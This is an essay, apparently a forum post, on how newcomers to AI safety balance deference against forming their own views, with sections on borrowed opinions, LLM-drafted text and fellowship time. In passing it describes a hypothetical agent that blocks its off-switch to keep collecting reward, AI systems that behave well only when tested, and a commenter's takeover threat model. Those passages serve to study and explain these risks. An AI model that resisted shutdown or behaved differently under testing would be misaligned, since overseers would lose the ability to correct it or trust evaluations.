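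- "About four years, but that's one researcher's estimate. I've checked the arithmetic and nothing else."
- "On my own reasoning I'd say 2040. I've moved to 2034 because a forecaster I trust says 2030."
- "I work on this mainly because people I respect do. I can also give you an argument for it, if you'd like one."
- "I don't have a view, and I don't know whom to trust about it."

The second sentence lets a listener count the student's reasoning and the forecaster's separately. Someone who knows the forecaster's work can also tell the student if she has misunderstood it. Benson-Tilsen makes the same point about Yudkowsky. If people had kept saying that they believed something because he did, others could have argued with his reasons, or checked whether he believed it at all, instead of facing what looked like general agreement.

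In *Tools for deferring gracefully*, Benson-Tilsen also suggests how to respond when somebody challenges a borrowed opinion. People often feel they have to defend the opinion or give it up, so they improvise arguments they don't really hold. They could instead name the person they trust and suggest that the challenger take the argument to that person. They can also say what would make them stop trusting that person, such as visible errors in an important argument or a record of plausible arguments that later turned out to be wrong.

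Sometimes the student doesn't need the borrowed claim. If she is deciding whether to take an introductory course on alignment, it is enough that AI might match people at most intellectual work during her career, and she can argue for that herself. She doesn't have to choose between 2030 and 2040.

Benson-Tilsen considers it most respectable to do original work on a question, respectable enough to defer openly, and least respectable to defer while pretending not to. Listeners have to accept this ranking too, or people who admit they are deferring will look worse than those who hide it. When Gaensbauer asked people whom they were deferring to, they often didn't answer.

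Disclosure doesn't help people who haven't noticed that they are deferring, including many newcomers. Benson-Tilsen has watched many newcomers at workshops ask established researchers what was important and what to work on, but never found a way to make them see that they were adopting a consensus.

Still, some people separate their own judgement from other people's. In *broad timelines*, an EA Forum discussion, one writer gives about a 25 per cent chance that AI will fully automate AI research and development within two and a half years, and 50 per cent within five. The writer adds that deferring to other experts wouldn't make these timelines much longer, and that the arguments for them aren't clear-cut. Readers can tell from this that the figures are mostly the writer's own judgement.

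### Opinions drafted by language models

Newcomers can now get a fluent argument for almost any position from a language model, and they may not notice how much of their opinion came from the model.

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) studied people writing about whether social media is good for society. An assistant based on GPT-3, a much older model than today's, suggested text whenever they paused. The researchers had instructed it to favour one side. They interviewed 19 writers while replaying their sessions, and analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions.

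Many writers had barely begun to think when the assistant made a suggestion, and they switched from coming up with ideas to deciding whether they agreed with it. They often kept text they didn't exactly believe but didn't object to. One writer had planned to discuss the benefits of social media but ended up writing about its harms because the suggestions "weren't wrong". Another denied being influenced because they had rejected some of the suggestions. The writers felt in control because they could delete anything, but they couldn't choose which ideas the assistant offered.

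People who saw suggestions on a topic were more likely to write about it, even in the parts they typed themselves. Some of this correlation may arise because the suggestions also depended on what people had already written. The interviews are better evidence that writers failed to notice the influence.

Readers can get the wrong impression too. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had 2,939 people write paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI. Another 11,091 people read them without knowing which were which. These readers judged the writers more opinionated and more competent when they had used AI. The writers objected to many of the distortions but still preferred the AI-assisted text after learning about them. If the same happens with writing about AI risk, readers will mistake a newcomer's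 tentative guess for the firm view of someone who knows the subject.

Benson-Tilsen argues in *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025) that people shouldn't share text from a large language model (LLM) as if they had written it. People who assert something put some of their reputation behind it and accept that others may ask what they meant, how they know and what they are still unsure about. Others can also trace the claim to its source, and may find that two apparent witnesses heard it from the same person. Someone who posts a model's text may be unable to answer any such questions. They don't know a surprising claim in the text well enough to post it unless they have investigated it, and if they have, they could write something more interesting themselves.

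One commenter replied that this depends on the text. If a post contains a long number that disproves a mathematical conjecture, anyone can check it, so it doesn't matter who or what produced it. A collection of interviews with Vietnam veterans would be worthless if a model had made it up. A timeline forecast falls in between, because readers can check the arithmetic but have to trust somebody's judgement about the inputs. Other commenters objected to Benson-Tilsen's claim that there is no thinking of the relevant kind behind a model's words. Benson-Tilsen pointed out that the advice doesn't depend on that claim, because even if a model has a mind, its text is not the testimony of the person who posts it.

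LessWrong drew on this essay for a new policy in 2026. Writers must put text that a model wrote or substantially edited into labelled blocks, and first-time writers may not submit any AI-written text. Neel Nanda objected that he often dictates a full draft, has a model tidy it up in his own style and then edits the result. He proposed that writers instead declare that they stand by a piece as much as if they had written every word. The moderators said his posts were fine, but they didn't trust people in general to make that judgement, having been surprised by how often even well-regarded users got it wrong.

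The EA Forum first asked writers to disclose their use of AI. Some disclosed things they didn't need to, while others posted low-effort AI text under a note claiming they had substantially edited it. In July 2026 the moderators switched to automatic labels based on an AI-text detector.

Both forums check who wrote the words but not who did the thinking. LessWrong exempts arguments that a person developed with a model's help and then wrote up unaided. A commenter on the EA Forum policy pointed out that people can follow a model's faulty reasoning and restate it in their own words without the text being labeled. In the memory experiment, people most often mistook ideas of this kind for their own. A newcomer can reduce the risk by writing down a rough answer before asking a model and keeping it next to the model's answer, so that they can later see what changed and why.

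## How much of a model each role needs, and what training programmes leave room for

How much of a model a newcomer should build depends on the decisions their job will involve. AISafety.info addresses its advice to people who make strategic decisions about AI risk, which leaves out many jobs. An engineer who runs someone else's experiments makes few such decisions, as does someone who books conference venues.

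Nanda and Shah realised only in the comments on Nanda's advice that they had different readers in mind. Nanda had written for people who already had some context on AI safety. Shah took this to mean researchers, "since obviously they're the ones who most need to form inside views". Nanda explained that he also meant people who were still deciding whether to enter the field, and people in policy, operations and community building. He had often seen others push these people strongly towards inside views too. Shah hadn't expected that, and suggested adding a note at the top saying who the post was for.

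Once they had sorted this out, they disagreed about very little. Nanda thought that future research leads could form their view on the job or after starting a PhD, while working under a mentor. Shah set a much lower bar for everyone else.

### Leading research and carrying it out

*How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, a guide from 2022, ties the need for one's own views to how much control a person has over the direction of their work. Research leads are useful mainly because they choose good projects, and research contributors because they carry projects out quickly. The guide gives rough requirements for each, where "research taste" means the ability to judge whether a question is worth pursuing:

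| Role | Research taste | Knowledge of alignment | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead, theoretical work | Extremely strong | Strong | Little or none |
| Lead, experimental work | Strong | Strong | Moderate |
| Contributor, experimental work | Moderate | Moderate | Strong |

Theoretical leads need the most taste because they so rarely get empirical feedback. By contrast, DeepMind was happy to talk to would-be contributors who knew only the basics, such as why an AI with almost any goal might seek resources. They could do useful work there without ever forming detailed views about alignment, but they would have to trust that DeepMind's research was valuable, and they couldn't lead any of it.

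Nanda was in roughly this position during his first months at Anthropic, and he didn't think the gaps in his understanding were holding him back much in the short term.

The two jobs overlap, however. Contributors still have to decide what to try when an experiment fails, and at DeepMind both engineers and scientists could lead a project if they persuaded their manager it was worth doing. People can also move from one job to the other sooner than they expect. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he took over his team at Google DeepMind after its head unexpectedly stepped down, a few months after Nanda joined. A contributor who has been building a model on the side is better prepared for this than one who planned to start after a promotion.

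In a passage that the career guide quotes, Shah describes newcomers who look at what others in an area are doing and spend a few minutes, or possibly hours, working out why. He did the same, and thinks it is a great way to begin. But he says many then carry on for years without looking for flaws in the reasoning, and he expects this to make much of their work "orders of magnitude less useful than it could be".

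According to the guide, people who are still learning machine learning don't need strong views on alignment. Undergraduates looking for research experience shouldn't worry about whether their project helps with alignment, and should choose a supervisor who has time for them. They should have thought quite carefully about alignment by the time they choose a PhD topic, because they will work on that topic for years.

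### Policy, operations and community building

For people who don't do research, Shah would ask only that they understand the arguments well enough to respond sensibly to new questions. He had considered testing this by asking them to describe an experiment that would show a goal-directed agent pursuing a "convergent instrumental subgoal", in enough detail that a programmer could build it today. This is a subgoal that helps with almost any goal, such as gaining resources or avoiding being switched off.

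Suppose a policy adviser proposes a game that lasts 100 steps. The agent collects one coin per step, but a supervisor switches it off after 50 steps unless it has spent five steps blocking the switch. An agent that blocks the switch collects 95 coins instead of 50. If a programmer trains an agent in this game, the agent will probably learn to block the switch. That shows little, because the training rewarded blocking and the agent may have learned it as a habit.

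The adviser could improve the experiment by starting with an agent that plans ahead and has only ever collected coins in games without a switch. The programmer gives it the rules of the new game and watches what it does, then repeats the test with a switch that does nothing. An agent that blocks the switch only when the switch works is protecting its supply of coins. An adviser who can explain why the original design is weaker has understood the argument about subgoals and could probably handle an unfamiliar question about it.

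Shah says people often call this level of understanding an inside view, so he still endorses the usual advice for less technical roles. But he would disagree with anyone who expected everybody in those roles to have a detailed opinion about which research agendas are most promising, one they could defend against criticism from senior researchers.

A policy adviser may find other people's models more useful than their own. One commenter on Nanda's advice thought that anyone who talks to governments, informs the public or sets strategy should build a good model of what their top five alignment researchers believe and why, but didn't think researchers whose job is to produce new ideas should start there. If a minister is considering a law that makes companies test AI systems before release, an adviser who knows the researchers' models can explain that the law would do a lot of good if dangerous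 behaviour shows up in tests, and much less if capable systems learn to behave well whenever someone is testing them. The minister can use that explanation even if the adviser has no idea which is more likely.

Operations staff mostly defer to authority, which Owen Cotton-Barratt distinguishes from epistemic deferring, or deferring to someone because they probably know better. People defer to authority because they have agreed to go along with someone's decisions. A person helping a friend cook may cut the carrots the friend's way while still thinking another way is better. On a large software project, somebody has to be able to settle the main design choices because the programmers can't all be expected to agree.

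Cotton-Barratt thinks effective altruists are too reluctant to ask for this second kind of deference, because they admire people who think for themselves. Leaders who can't ask staff to follow a plan the staff doubt may press them to believe in it instead, which coordinates people less well and does more damage to their thinking. He would rather see more people happily take jobs helping with somebody else's agenda without being fully convinced by it. An employee can then tell their manager, "I'm doing X because you told me to, but Y looks better to me," and the manager may realise that the employee needs to know the reasons for X to do it well.

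This means an operations manager doesn't need an opinion about interpretability, but they still have to choose which organisation to work for. For that decision, meeting Shah's lower bar and getting some well-informed advice is probably enough. One risk of this arrangement, Cotton-Barratt points out, is that people who act on an assumption every day because their boss asked them to can start to believe it.

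Community builders have less excuse for being vague, because other people adopt their views. Hyvärinen discovered this when someone took AI risk less seriously because of her doubts. A community builder doesn't need a firm view, but should be able to explain the main arguments and say which parts they have only heard from others.

It is harder to say whether organisers should also follow the movement's standard plans. In a forum discussion of deference, one participant, Stefan, argued that effective altruists defer too little, because people naturally give their own beliefs too much weight. Another replied that experienced people had advised against several projects that turned out to be far more valuable than a local group run according to the standard plan. One of the examples was the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose collapse in November 2022 makes the advice against it look better.

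### Funders

AISafety.info puts grantmakers in the same group as researchers. Emrik, the forum user who wrote about using reasons "as excuses to defer", would separate them. Emrik divides people by what they contribute to a community, while noting that nobody fits a single role all the time:

- Explorers look for important ideas that others have missed. They can afford to be wrong about things that other people get right, and they should avoid ending up with the same beliefs as everybody else.
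- Experts and forecasters try to reach accurate beliefs that others can safely adopt.
- Decision-makers allocate money, work or power. They do this well only if their beliefs are accurate, so they should defer whenever someone seems better informed and can tell them enough.

On this account, someone with a lot of money to give away should not diverge recklessly from the experts. But this makes decision-makers unsafe to copy, since their opinions are largely other people's. Many newcomers to alignment will be tempted to copy them anyway, because a few funders support much of the field.

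But funders can't defer well if they collect only their advisers' conclusions, as an example from the same forum discussion shows. Suppose two advisers assess a claim on which a grant depends, such as that a new safety method will work on larger models. Both start with odds of 1 to 6, a probability of about 14 per cent. The first finds evidence and moves to 2 to 1, or 67 per cent. The second finds independent evidence and moves to 1 to 2, or 33 per cent.

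Both advisers found evidence for the claim. The first adviser's evidence multiplied the odds by 12 and the second's by 3, so together they turn odds of 1 to 6 into 6 to 1 (12 × 3 ÷ 6 = 6), or a probability of about 86 per cent. A funder who averages the two advisers' answers gets only 50 per cent. The sceptical adviser's report should instead make the funder more confident than the favourable report did alone.

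To work this out, the funder has to know where each adviser started and whether they used the same evidence. If both had relied on one experiment, multiplying would count that experiment twice. So a funder needs enough of a model to ask why the advisers disagree and to understand the answers. That is a higher bar than Shah sets for people outside research, but the funder still doesn't need their own research agenda.

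### Borrowing judgement while learning

Whatever role they choose, newcomers know less at first than the people around them. Cotton-Barratt thinks deferring can either speed up their learning or slow it down. People who act on their own models find out sooner where those models are wrong, so those who always defer take longer to master a subject. But early on, he recommends that learners defer provisionally, assuming that what they hear is correct while staying intensely curious about why it might be. Advice on what to pay attention to is especially useful, because a learner who wrongly thinks something is unimportant may never look at it long enough to find out.

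In Shah's example of Alice and Bob, much depends on how fully the two can talk. A student who has read only one article and guesses what its author would say learns very little and may guess wrong.

Cotton-Barratt limits this advice to subjects where people roughly agree on how to measure progress. His examples are a new subfield of chemistry and riding a unicycle. He is more confused about what to recommend for unsettled questions, including which of the world's problems to work on. A new alignment researcher faces both kinds of question. They can safely start by copying how a good lab runs experiments, but his advice doesn't cover whose research agenda to join.

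A governance researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, then near the end of a PhD, had blunter advice for people in their first couple of years, which was to think of themselves as startup founders whose customers are the research community. The researcher warned that they might want to maximise their impact but didn't yet know what has an impact. Between 80 and 100 per cent of their project ideas would be bad, and they might not see this until years later.

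The researcher advises newcomers to write down at least ten ideas and ask someone senior to pick the best few, because a single idea tends to get polite interest, which is weak evidence of its quality. The researcher also advises them to extend existing lines of work, go where an experienced person is willing to supervise them, and consider projects that involve a lot of drudgery, since established researchers have less time for it and a beginner can contribute what they can't. The researcher interviewed about 40 AI researchers for the PhD, which led people to treat the researcher as an expert on certain topics.

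One of the researcher's successes began when OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early language model, and many AI researchers reacted angrily on Twitter. The researcher dropped the day's plans and catalogued their tweets. Colleagues were surprisingly excited by the catalogue, so the researcher added some statistics and then changed the direction of the PhD. A later idea, about how companies could give people controlled access to AI systems, got a lukewarm response at first. By then the researcher had enough experience to write the paper anyway, and readers liked the idea more once they saw a draft.

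This is close to the opposite of telling beginners to form their own view, but it still requires some thought about what matters. The researcher recommends imagining that a project produces a strong, unexpected result, then asking whether any government or AI company should act differently because of it. Someone who can't think of one that should act differently should probably choose another project.

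One commenter doubted that the advice would work outside governance, which divides fairly neatly into sub-problems that senior people can hand to junior ones. In AI safety, the commenter thought, the best early-career work seemed to come from people who followed their curiosity and ignored authority. As a warning, the commenter cited physics, where for decades young researchers who wondered what quantum mechanics really meant were told that it was a bad topic and that they should calculate instead. They came to prefer difficult calculations, and the foundations of quantum computing may have arrived much later than they could have. A beginner who tries to please senior people may likewise give up a good question for one that someone is already willing to supervise.

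Another commenter thought that more than 95 per cent of incoming AI PhD students at Berkeley had bad ideas, in the startup advice's sense. The commenter said these students don't know the existing work, misunderstand what the field is trying to do, or lack the intuitions that come from practical experience. Even among students who go on to do the best work, the commenter guessed that the figure was probably above 80 per cent. The commenter agreed that it would be bad to swap a good question for a more convenient one, and wanted established researchers to hold strong beliefs, even against the consensus.

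These percentages are guesses, but both commenters can be right. If five students in a hundred have a good unusual idea, most of the hundred will do better by taking advice, but the field could still lose more from those five dropping their ideas than it gains from the rest taking advice. The list of ten ideas reduces that risk and takes little effort. The researcher recommends keeping the list permanently and adding to it, so a student can work on the senior person's favourite for now and return to the unusual one later.

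### What fellowships leave time for

Many newcomers get their first mentor through a fellowship, a short programme in which they do research on AI safety or governance. The post that contrasted alignment with chemistry drew on one-to-one conversations with roughly 75 fellows at five of these programmes (ERA, IAPS, GovAI, LASR and Pivotal). Some conversations were about careers or research feedback, and others were casual. Some drifted to questions such as how hard alignment is. When they did, the writer would admit to finding these questions exhausting and feeling bad that so much research depended on the answers.

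The writer thinks a large fraction of fellows can't do any of the following:

- Take someone coherently through at least one threat model, a step-by-step account of how AI could cause a catastrophe.
- Simulate a leading researcher's worldview well enough to predict their opinion on a new question.
- Write down their own threat model and notice where they are stuck, confused or deferring.

The first of these is close to what Shah would expect of people who do no research. If the writer is right, many people in selective research programmes don't meet the standard Shah would set for an operations manager.

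The post gives four reasons why fellows skip this stage. Fellowships last 8 to 12 weeks, which is barely long enough to get a project going. Mentors usually have an agenda, and a good mentee works on a well-defined piece of it instead of questioning the whole approach, though quite a few mentors let fellows do mostly what they like. Fellows also want jobs afterwards, and employers can assess a paper more easily than a better understanding of why alignment is hard. Finally, admitting to colleagues at an elite AI risk fellowship that you don't know why superintelligent AI would be dangerous is embarrassing, so the most confused people are the least likely to do it. One reader suggested that such a fellow should say they don't know *whether* it is dangerous, which is more accurate and might make it easier to think freely.

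This is one person's impression, and nobody tested the fellows, so "a large fraction" isn't a count. Most of the 75 were governance fellows, and the writer is less sure about technical researchers. The writer also fits the description and admits to projecting. The conversations could mislead in either direction, because some fellows will have hidden their confusion, while those who raised the hardest questions may have been thinking about them most.

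The post recommends three exercises for fellows who recognise themselves in its description. The first is to write out the case for AI risk, much as Nanda suggests, but without consulting anything. The second is to spend perhaps five hours a week studying one senior researcher's published writing. The third is to aim, by the end of the fellowship, to explain at least one threat model to an intelligent outsider without appealing to anyone's authority.

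Some arithmetic shows how much of this fits into a fellowship. Nanda's 10 per cent for high-level thinking comes to four hours in a 40-hour week. Here is how that compares with other suggestions:

| Use of time | Hours |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent of an 8-week fellowship | 32 |
| 10 per cent of a 12-week fellowship | 48 |
| Studying one senior researcher throughout, at 5 hours a week | 40–60 |
| An introductory alignment course, at 5 hours a week for 8 weeks | 40 |
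| Three full weeks spent questioning the mentor's whole approach | 120 |
| Active reading of alignment work, for people who enjoy it | 500 |

The last figure and the course hours come from the career guide. A fellow who follows one senior researcher and spends three weeks on questioning would use at least a quarter of the programme, which is more than Nanda's 10 per cent, and few mentors would welcome that. Nanda does suggest spending more than 10 per cent early in a career, but a fellowship is an awkward time to do it.

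People have more time to form a view before a fellowship. The guide quotes Buck Shlegeris's advice that students should spend a couple of hours a week reading whatever interests them about AI safety and effective altruism. He suggests they aim to think carefully about most of the important questions during their time at college, without trying to understand everything at once. Two hours a week over a four-year degree is about 400 hours, roughly ten times what a fellow could spare.

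The post's writer also grants that the best way to form a view may be to do a lot of research with good mentors and learn from the dead ends. Many researchers developed their best intuitions this way. A fellowship that pushes people to produce something is probably better than one that produces 30 deeply confused people and no papers, so the writer asks only for more balance. One former MATS participant says they formed inside views by doing the programme under the researcher Owain Evans, which suggests, though from a single case, that a mentor's agenda doesn't have to hinder people from forming their own views.

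The writer holds that people who don't feel deeply confused about AI risk probably haven't confronted their assumptions. Some readers disagreed, and one commenter offered a threat model a few lines long. If people build something smarter than any human that pursues goals, learns from experience and is cheap to copy, the commenter argued, they will have "wound up on the wrong side of Darwin". Humans would be too expensive and too slow to compete, and at best the AI would keep them as people keep dogs. The commenter could usually explain this to anyone with a rough grasp of evolution or colonial history, and didn't find it especially deep or confusing.

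A fellow who gave this explanation would complete the third exercise. But the argument rests on the commenter's stated assumption that nobody can control something much smarter than themselves, which other readers disputed. One imagined a superintelligence aligned to stay in its box, answer a single mathematical question and shut itself down. The commenter's model is clear and may be right, although most of the technical problem lies in that assumption. Explaining a threat model may be enough for a policy adviser, but a future research lead would also need to investigate whether the assumption holds.

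### What programmes reward

A fellow who wants to spend time on such questions also has to think about the next application. The hurdles the career guide described in 2022 were mostly technical skill and publications. Practising coding puzzles would probably help people get into a machine learning bootcamp run by Redwood Research, an alignment organisation. DeepMind's rough test for research engineers whose interests matched the team's was whether they could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. A decent chance at a top 20 PhD programme required roughly one first-author workshop paper and another paper as about third author at a major conference.

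These tests are sensible for contributors but less suitable for future leads, who also need strong views on alignment and usually reach the job through a PhD. Someone who has to publish twice before applying has good reason to leave the big questions until later. The guide warns that reading a lot about alignment is worse advice for people trying to get into a competitive PhD programme, because they need the time for research. Entry requirements may well have changed, but the post's complaint about visible output suggests that applicants still have an incentive to put off the big questions.

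Some people involved in fellowships do urge participants to think about the whole problem. In his final advice to fellows at the PIBBSxILIAD programme, Jeremy told them to understand every step between their work and a full solution, and to change topic if one of the steps turned out to be wrong. He also told them not to trust employers, mentors, colleagues or funders to do this for them. In most fields, people should choose work that suits their current skills, but Jeremy thinks alignment is different because a newcomer can catch up with the frontier of a subfield fairly easily.

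Jeremy admits that this attitude is somewhat associated with becoming a crackpot. To guard against that, Jeremy advises fellows to break their plans into small steps, explain their ideas clearly and often, and help with other people's research as training for their own. A beginner who follows this advice will spend much of the first year or two doing what the governance researcher recommends. But Jeremy wants beginners to keep checking whether the work leads anywhere, while the governance researcher would leave more of that judgement to senior people for now.

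The post's writer suggests that fellowship directors encourage each participant to set a goal for reducing their confusion, alongside the usual ones for research and networking. The writer assumes directors have noticed the problem and found it hard to solve. One easy step would be to ask fellows for a one-page threat model in the first week and again in the last, and to have someone other than their mentor read both. This would give fellows a reason to set aside a few hours for the exercise. Directors would also learn how many fellows can't yet write a threat model, and whether a few months of research had helped.
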